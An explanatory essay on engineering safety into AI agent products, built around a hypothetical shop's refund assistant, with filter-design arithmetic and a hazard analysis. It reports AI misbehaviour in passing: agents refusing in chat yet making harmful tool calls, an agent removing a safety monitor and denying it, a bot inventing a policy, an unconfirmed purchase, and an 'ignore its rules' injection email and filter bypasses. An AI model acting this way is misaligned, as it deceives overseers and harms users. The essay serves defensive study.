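# What Safety Engineering for AI Products Has to Cover Beyond Filtering Outputs

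## What an AI product is made of and what an output filter sees

An AI product is a model plus everything a company adds to it before offering it to users: instructions, data connections, memory, tools, logs, an interface and operating rules. Product safety means keeping the product from harming people. When most products were chatbots that only answered questions, this work centred on text. Developers trained models to refuse harmful requests and added output filters. These filters, usually classifiers, check the content of text a model receives or produces and block or change the text based on what they find.

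*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from systems that returned one quick answer per question to systems that work in a lasting store of files, with logs, permissions and reusable procedures. Many of the newer systems are agents, AI products in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent can send money to the wrong person even if everything it writes is polite. The people who build, buy and regulate these products disagree about whether such an error is a safety issue and who should answer for it.

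### One request, from email to log

A hypothetical online kitchenware shop has an assistant that reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and remembers past conversations. A customer, Ruth Hale, writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

Before Ruth's email reaches the model, software adds instructions she cannot see, such as the shop's refund rules and a list of available tools. A retriever then searches the shop's documents for passages that resemble the email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual method, in which the retriever turns the query into a list of numbers, finds the stored passages whose numbers are nearest, and appends those passages to the model's input. Here it would probably fetch the current returns policy, but last year's would match about as well.

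Memory enters the prompt in a similar way. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a design in which either the surrounding software writes an entry at the user's request or the agent writes one itself, and a recall step picks a few entries to insert into the next prompt. The shop's assistant might recall a note from the spring that Ruth was recovering from surgery and wanted parcels left at the back door.

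All of this reaches the model as one long text. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, in this case "look up order 4417". Ordinary software runs the function and returns the record. The model may then call a second tool to refund £38 to the card on that order. Ruth gets her reply only after these steps are finished. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input.

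The product also keeps a log, which developers use to work out afterwards what an agent did. *AutoSpec* (2026), a method for improving the safety rules that govern agents, treats such a log as a sequence of events, each with a time, an event type, a snapshot of the system's state, an action and the tool's output. The shop's log therefore holds a second copy of Ruth's complaint, her address and perhaps the note about her surgery.

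The example is close to what researchers already test. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a retail domain with databases of users, products and orders, and tools that find a customer by email address or by name and postcode. *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-calling agents and still uses the benchmark, lists 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks for the retail domain. Seven of the domain's 15 tools can change the records.

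### Where a filter can look

In the simplest arrangement, a filter checks the prompt going into the model and the answer coming out. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* calls this the model boundary, and warns that no check there runs between the model choosing a tool's arguments and the tool executing. Products that combine several agents can leave more unchecked. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, output checks in its agent toolkit run only for the agent that produces the final output. If the shop's assistant handed Ruth's case to a separate refund agent and then wrote the reply itself, the output check would not run on the refund agent. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that carries out the action.

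Vendors have been extending their checks beyond the model's reply. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four places where a filter can scan: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification names eight points, from start-up to shutdown, at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced content checks on tool traffic at a gateway outside the agent's code.

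Filtering at more points does not change what most of these filters look for. The Foundry list includes hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, attempts to attack the model, copyrighted material and personal information. One preview entry, "task adherence", comes closer to checking whether an action fits the request. A call that mistakenly refunds £38 on order 4471 instead of 4417 contains nothing hateful or violent to detect at any of the four points.

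| Step | Text a filter could inspect | What that text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | The message | Whether the sender owns the order |
| Retrieved documents | The passages | Whether the policy is still in force |
| Memory | The recalled notes | Whether the shop should still hold them |
| Tool call | Function name and arguments | Whether this is the right order and the right card |
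| Tool result | The returned record | Whose record it is |
| Reply | The final wording | Whether it is true |
| Log | The stored copy | Who can open it, and when the shop will delete it |

A model can refuse a harmful request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on plainly harmful requests and found such cases in all of them. Even with safety reminders in the instructions, 219 cases remained. A filter that checked only the reply would have missed them.

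Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured a related gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, posed each request both as plain chat and with tools available, and scored the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. The low figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. All five models were open-weight and of modest size, and the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The percentages may not carry over to the strongest current products, but anyone who wants to know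 what an agent will do still has to test its actions.

### Five failures in harmless text

Ruth's request is innocent, which makes the shop's problem harder for a filter to catch. Suppose the model swaps two digits and looks up order 4471, which belongs to another customer, Martin Osei. The assistant might then tell Ruth that her toaster reached 12 Mill Lane on Tuesday. A filter for personal data could flag the address, but the shop's correct replies contain addresses too, and nothing in the sentence shows whose address it is. Even if the reply leaves the address out, the assistant has still opened Martin's record.

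If the model issues the refund, £38 goes to Martin's card and Ruth reads that her money is on its way. The shop probably won't find out that it refunded the wrong person until Ruth complains again. Agents already on the market have mishandled payments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without getting the required confirmation from the user.

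In a third failure, the shop answers Ruth correctly but then keeps her emails, her address and the note about her surgery for years. The reply doesn't show retention, meaning how long a company keeps prompts, outputs, memories and logs, and for what purpose. *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, by the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler, describes how he found about 3.7 million records from the customer-service chatbots of Sears Home Services, an American repair firm, in three databases with no password or encryption. SC Media reported that the records ran from 2024 to 2026 and included nearly 1.4 million audio recordings of calls. The missing password caused the exposure, but long storage made it larger, so Fowler recommends limiting how long data is kept. His account doesn't report any misuse of the records.

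The assistant can also invent a policy, for instance by telling Ruth that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when its limit is 30. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports a real case at Cursor, a coding product. Users who were logged out when they switched devices wrote to support, and a bot signing itself "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, and customers reported cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised. The bot's answer would have passed any test for offensive or dangerous content.

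Finally, the reply can create a legal claim against the shop. Suppose the assistant kindly tells Ruth that the shop never refunds sale items. If the kettle was faulty, British consumer law may entitle her to a refund regardless of the shop's policy. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, uses refund handling as an example and tells businesses to check that an agent's decisions reflect customers' statutory rights. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the affected customers.

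### Safety, security, privacy and reliability

Safety means avoiding harm, security means resisting attackers, privacy means using personal data properly, and reliability means doing the task correctly. Writers often blur these terms, especially safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates those two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. In the paper's example, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so the receiver can detect whether noise on the line has altered the text. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

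Lin and colleagues also point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. That broader sense suits a product better, because Martin suffers the same loss whether his address leaks through a mistake or an attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) likewise notes that a successful attack can produce the behaviour that safety work is meant to prevent.

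In the shop, the categories overlap differently from case to case. An attacker might send an email telling the assistant to ignore its rules and forward the last ten orders. This is prompt injection, text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, and it exploits a security weakness. If the assistant complies, privacy fails too. If one of the orders reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, that person is in physical danger. The swapped digits exposed Martin's order through poor reliability, without any attacker. An assistant that handles every request perfectly can still violate privacy through its logs.

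Reliability and safety are the easiest pair to confuse, since fewer mistakes usually mean less harm. The chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning distinguishes them with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even with thinner walls. The valve addresses a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For the shop, a better model is like thicker walls, and a cap on the size of any refund is like the valve because it limits what a mistake can cost.

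Rabanser and colleagues bring the same thinking to agents. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose. They score safety separately, as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An assistant that commits a minor breach in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a grave breach in 2%. A shop owner would hardly think the two equal. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging can hide rare disasters, and the arithmetic suggests that even the separate score needs its two parts shown side by side.

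### Who is involved, and what they dispute

Ruth's refund involves several parties. A provider is a company that develops a model or an AI product and offers it under its own name. The shop may depend on two providers: an AI developer that supplies the model and a software firm that builds the assistant on top of it. The shop is the deployer, the business that uses the product in its own work. Ruth is the user. Martin is an affected third party because he took no part in the conversation, but the assistant opened his order and may have passed on his address.

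People disagree about how much product safety should cover. On a narrow view, safety work belongs on the model and its filters, and a £38 refund sent to the wrong card is a matter for quality control, data protection and contract law. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, and argues that an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the environment where it runs. The Carnegie Mellon chapter goes further, arguing that a model by itself cannot be unsafe because harm arises only when a system interacts with the world. The disagreement is partly about which safeguards prevent the harms that people actually suffer, which is a factual question, and partly about whether errors like the misdirected refund should count as safety problems.

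The other dispute is about who should do each part of the work and who should pay. The AI developer can change the model for everyone at once but has never seen the shop's order database. The software firm decides which checks the assistant comes with. The shop chooses what data to connect and how large a refund to allow, often without the skill to test the result. The Competition and Markets Authority says a business is responsible to British consumers for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even when another company designed the agent. Ruth can therefore pursue the shop, but this doesn't settle whether the shop can recover its loss from the software firm. Nor does it settle whether providers should face strict liability, which would make them pay for a defective product even if they had taken every reasonable care.

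## The case for keeping safety work on the model and its filters

Hardly anyone argues that all safety work belongs on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on where and how people use a model. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. He accepted that other safeguards belong in the surrounding system or the place of use. He wrote that choosing where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach don't help.

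This turns a dispute about what safety is into a practical choice about where each safeguard works best. For some harms, putting the safeguard in the model has clear advantages.

### What a provider can do that a shop cannot

If an AI developer discovers that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent when the request is worded a certain way, it can retrain the model or update its filters. Every business using the hosted model then gets the fix, including the kitchenware shop, whose owner doesn't need to know about the weakness. A business running its own downloaded copy has to install the new version itself. Filters are especially convenient because a team can update them without retraining the model, and one set serves many products. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe these advantages in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, though they criticize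 relying on filters.

Small deployers could not do this work themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a set of filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a single version, which is about 43 working weeks for one person. A small deployer would also need some way to judge whether the answers could help someone make such a weapon.

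A provider can centrally fix only what is wrong in almost every product, though. Google advises developers to picture the model at the centre of a product, with safeguards that reject out-of-bounds inputs and outputs, but it leaves each developer to write the content policy. In Google's example, an app that suggests family activities might ban violent content, while one that summarises science fiction plots might need it.

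Some abilities are dangerous in nearly any product. No shop assistant, homework tutor or coding tool needs to give instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some content is a problem in any context. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly reserves rules that nobody can override mainly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. Most other guidance consists of defaults that developers and users can change.

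*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, draws a more general distinction between alignment and capability control. Alignment, which means training a model to act as people intend, often depends on context and preference, while capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers can impose these limits through the training data, changes to the model's internals, or guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in its own way when used alone.

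### The argument for a narrow remit

How much a safety team should be responsible for is a separate question. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research topics belong to the field. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) mentions a broad definition of safety, that nothing bad happens as a result of training or deploying a model, but covers only technical ways to prevent large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly limits its report on severe threats to safeguards in the model and the system around it, leaving out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

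Within a company, the argument for giving the safety team a narrow remit is that its attention is limited. Suppose the software firm behind the shop's assistant records 400 misdirected refunds in a month and no attempts to build a weapon. If one team handles both, the refunds will fill its meetings, because customers are angry about them and the team can measure its progress in reducing them. The team can keep postponing tests of whether the model would help someone grow a pathogen. Privacy lawyers, security engineers, reliability engineers and contract lawyers already handle the everyday problems under their own laws and standards, but if the safety team neglects the pathogen tests, probably no one else in the company will run them.

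The argument relies on a plausible guess about how organisations behave, and it works only if other departments know what the safety team has left to them. Burt and colleagues describe companies where they don't know this. Engineers under time pressure treat filters as the main safeguard, while legal and privacy staff often misunderstand what filters can catch. A refund to the wrong card concerns several departments, so each can reasonably assume another is handling it. A company that limits its safety team to the model and its filters needs to make someone else responsible for refunds.

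### How a filter decides

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the product blocks anything above a chosen threshold. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so the product can stop the answer partway. Some answers look harmful only when read with the request, so Anthropic's newer systems use an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the request.

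Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them seek help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones each day.

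- Harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95, with 5 missed.
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000.
- Share of blocks that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

About 98 of every 100 blocks are false alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks,

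correct share of blocks = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Half the blocks would be correct if the filter wrongly stopped only about one harmless request in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in the example.

Now suppose the provider lowers the threshold, so that the filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones. It stops four more people seeking a weapon and turns away about 33,000 more innocent users, or more than 8,000 for each additional person stopped. That may be acceptable for keeping someone from making a pathogen, but it would be unreasonable for catching rude language. Strict filters therefore make more sense for a few severe harms than for everything.

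False alarms also harm some users more than others, since a toxicologist may lose a tool she uses every day while a student with an idle question loses little. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their less compute-intensive detectors flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

A provider can reduce the trade-off by checking in two stages. The first check is cheap and can raise many false alarms, because it passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's latest published design, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model computes anyway as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run, and it averages its scores over neighbouring pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't set it off. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange,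 and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Since that figure includes correct flags, false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

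### Results from deployed classifiers

An earlier version required much more compute. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that its filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. They counted an attack as revealing a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

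| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement of the older design gave 0.073%.

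The gain in resistance to attack is less certain, because it depends on very few events. At the older design's rate, we would expect 198,000 attempts to turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds.

No tester in the reward programme got all eight answers out of the newest system at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find a way to do this against the design with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with broad blocking of chemistry, biology and cyber topics, and that someone got past it within two days. Filters can still slow misuse. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's newest design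 took 30 hours to find. A provider that relies on filters has to keep looking for new attacks and updating the filters after release.

### Relying on the model's own judgment

A filter separately checks what a model reads or writes. Developers also try to train the model itself to behave well. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and the company revised it on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

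OpenAI's revised Model Spec organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A content filter cannot fully check whether a model has accounted for those consequences.

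Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant and, in a later conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The model should leave the pregnancy out of the message. It can do so by considering who will read the message, whereas a filter that blocked every mention of pregnancy would also block many harmless messages.

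*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI is trying to avoid both a model that follows a foolish instruction exactly and one that overrules people for their own good.

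OpenAI left the rules against catastrophic misuse unchanged. But it moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays the AI model Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

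The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow it. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Can better judgment replace knowledge of the situation?

Critics of the narrow view object that a filter checks content, while many harms depend on authority and consequences. Burt and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reveals one user's confidential information to another without using a banned word. An assistant can also give misleading financial advice or discriminate against a protected group without using one. All three writers work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and their description of simple word filters understates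 what systems like Anthropic's can do. Their point still applies to better classifiers, which would also let the misdirected £38 refund through.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that a well-trained model judges actions as well as words. Before issuing the refund, a careful model would notice that the email came from Ruth Hale but order 4471 belongs to Martin Osei. OpenAI's guidance on side effects similarly calls for models to minimise irreversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. A model that followed it might ask Ruth to confirm her order number before issuing the refund. Such training would apply in every shop that uses the model, just as a better weapons filter would.

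The reply is convincing for mistakes that appear in text the model can see. Even then, the shop would be relying on the model that misread the order number to catch its own error. Gupta and colleagues also showed that good behaviour in chat does not guarantee good behaviour with tools.

Other mistakes depend on facts the model doesn't have. If a thief writes from Ruth's email account, the name and the order will match. If the shop's database still contains last year's returns policy, the model may follow it. The model also doesn't control how long the shop keeps its logs, unless someone gives it that job. OpenAI acknowledges in its March account of the Spec that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or the safeguards outside the model. The company adds that the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product, and that memory, monitoring and policy enforcement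 matter too.

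## The case for treating safety as a property of the whole system

Aerospace engineers found decades ago that a system can be dangerous even when each of its parts works properly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

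Another case comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the whole ferry system stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

The kitchenware shop could have an accident of this kind if Ruth herself mistyped her order number as 4471. The model would look up that order and the refund tool would pay £38 to the card on it, which is Martin's, even though both were working as designed.

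Older methods of safety analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer behind the gas tank example, argues that this works only if parts behave the same way alone as they do together. She treats safety as an emergent property of the system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and no part has it by itself. In her view, preventing accidents requires controls that keep the system within limits, as air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Software, staff, managers or a regulator can provide this control.

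### How the idea reached AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that operators' errors come partly from the conditions they work in. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Replacing the driver would not have fixed any of those three problems.

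In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects to equating safety with a system that does what people intend. A self-driving car, for example, has an ordinary requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake or swerve sharply. The shop's assistant could likewise settle refunds as quickly as the shop's owner wants, at Martin's expense. OpenAI's current guidance on side effects addresses some of this, so Khlaaf's criticism fits the alignment work of 2023 better than that of 2026.

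Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position with a different argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email can read like any other message asking someone to click a link. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. The engineering record that Leveson and Dobbe draw on provides better support for the case about accidents.

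### Five layers where failures hide

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, sort the less visible failures of AI systems into five layers. They worry most about failures that look like ordinary work and make people less able to notice mistakes. The shop examples below are hypothetical, but the proposed measures come from the paper.

| Layer | What has to hold | Failure at the shop | Possible measure |
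|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic integrity | The product represents evidence and uncertainty honestly | The assistant presents last year's returns policy as current | How often people accept wrong recommendations |
| Control integrity | Permissions and limits hold under attack | A stranger's email gets the assistant to forward ten orders | Unauthorised tool uses per 1,000 calls |
| Temporal integrity | The product stays safe across sessions, memories and updates | A false note saved in May leads to a wrong refund in July | How often planted content carries over into later sessions |
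| Organisational integrity | People can still check, overrule and learn | An employee approves 300 refunds a day without opening an order | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Ecosystem integrity | The wider supply of information stays varied and open to checking | The assistant retrieves product advice that other AI products wrote | Share of retrieved sources that are synthetic, duplicated or of uncertain origin |

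Improving one layer can weaken another. Retrieval may make the assistant's answers more accurate, but it also gives an attacker a place to hide instructions. Kasneci and Kasneci call their article a perspective piece and don't estimate how common these failures are. A shop owner could use their layers to decide where to look for problems, but she would still have to work out which rules her refund tool needs.

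### A hazard analysis of the refund assistant

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for deriving such rules. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the reason in its email to colleagues. The steps of STPA also work for the refund assistant.

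An analyst begins with losses, which can be anything that the people involved value and would not accept losing. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, include damaged reputations and legal entanglements as well as injuries. For the shop, four losses will do:

- L1: Someone loses money.
- L2: Private information reaches a person who should not have it.
- L3: A customer goes without a remedy that the law gives her.
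- L4: The shop faces a legal claim or loses its good name.

The next step is to list the hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes. Likewise, the shop's owner cannot control who reads over Ruth's shoulder, but she can control whether Ruth's email includes Martin's address.

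- H1: The shop has paid a refund that the order does not justify (L1, L4).
- H2: Someone can see customer data that they have no right to see (L2, L4).
- H3: The shop has turned down a refund that it owes (L1, L3, L4).

Turning each hazard around gives a basic constraint, such as "the shop must not pay a refund that the order does not justify".

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The shop's owner sets the refund rules, the software firm turns them into instructions and tools, the model chooses a tool call, and payment software moves the money. After the wrong refund, the payment software correctly reports that it paid £38 on order 4471, but the diagram shows that nobody compares this report with Ruth's complaint. The owner therefore has no way to notice a bad refund until a customer writes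 in again.

With the diagram finished, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can cause a hazard. For the command "issue a refund", they look like this:

| Way the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The kettle is faulty and the law requires a refund, but the assistant issues none | H3 |
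| The controller gives it | The assistant refunds an order that the sender did not place | H1 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant pays after Ruth's bank has already returned her money | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, since a refund happens at one moment | None |

The last row matters for actions that continue over time. Access to Martin's record, for example, can outlast the conversation that called for it.

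Each entry has to describe the real situation and leave out what the model believed about it. The model's belief belongs to the next step, in which the analyst looks for causes. A refund on an order that the sender did not place could come about in several ways:

- The model swaps two digits.
- Ruth mistypes the number, and nothing in the product checks who placed the order.
- A thief writes from Ruth's email account.
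- An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the model follows it.

Some hazards arise even when the model gives the right command. If the payment software times out and repeats the call, Ruth may receive £76. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look for such faults between the command and its effect. They also say analysts should keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

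Leveson and Thomas count four steps and treat requirements as their product. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, makes deriving requirements a fifth step. The refund assistant yields at least six:

| Requirement | Hazards | Who is best placed to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Before it opens an order or pays a refund, the product must establish that the sender placed the order. A matching email address is not enough. | H1, H2 | Software firm |
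| Refunds on an order must never total more than the customer paid, counting repeated calls and money that her bank has returned. | H1 | Software firm |
| The assistant must work only from the returns policy now in force. | H1, H3 | Shop |
| A person must decide before the shop refuses a refund that the law may require. | H3 | Shop |
| The shop must be able to spot and reverse a wrong refund without waiting for a complaint. | H1 | Shop and software firm |
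| Memories and logs must not keep customer data after the shop has stopped needing it. | H2 | Shop and software firm |

A content filter could not enforce any of these requirements, and none of them calls for a better model. A more accurate model would swap digits less often, but the shop would still need the first requirement because Ruth can make the same mistake. This result depends partly on which losses the analysis lists, though. If the list had included "someone learns how to make a weapon", the analysis would have produced a requirement for the AI developer, who would probably have met it with training and filters. STPA can therefore include the work that defenders of the narrow view care about.

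Doshi and colleagues also turned their calendar requirements into formal rules on tool calls and data flows, which software outside the model would enforce. They then searched a mathematical model of the agent for violations. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data into an email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants. The search covered only sequences up to a limited length, and they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working product.

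### Safety cases and products that keep changing

In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, companies use a safety case to argue that a product meets its requirements. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined setting. The dangers depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

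Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The shop might claim that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. Its argument could be that realistic test emails give a fair picture of real ones, and its evidence could be 3,000 test refunds without a wrong payment. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

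*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

so 3,000 clean tests support the claim with 95% confidence. At 200 refunds a month, the shop could still expect up to one wrong payment every five months.

Suppose the AI developer updates the hosted model overnight. The 3,000 tests were run on a version the shop no longer uses. Lee and colleagues note that such updates can happen outside the control of the business that relies on the model, so the business cannot freeze the version it assessed. The shop's own changes can also make the test results out of date. An extra line in the instructions, such as "be generous with regular customers", may change which refunds the model approves. A new tool for issuing store credit may let money out by a route that the ownership check does not cover.

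The people around the product also change their behaviour. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. In the busy weeks before Christmas, the shop's owner might raise the refund limit from £50 to £200 to shorten the queue. An employee who has approved a thousand correct refunds may stop opening the orders before approving more.

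If ordinary software checks that the sender is the person who placed the order, a test of that check stays valid when the model changes, as long as every payment still goes through the check. Evidence that the model itself is careful does not carry over in the same way. A shop that expects frequent updates therefore has reason to base its safety case on fixed checks as far as it can.

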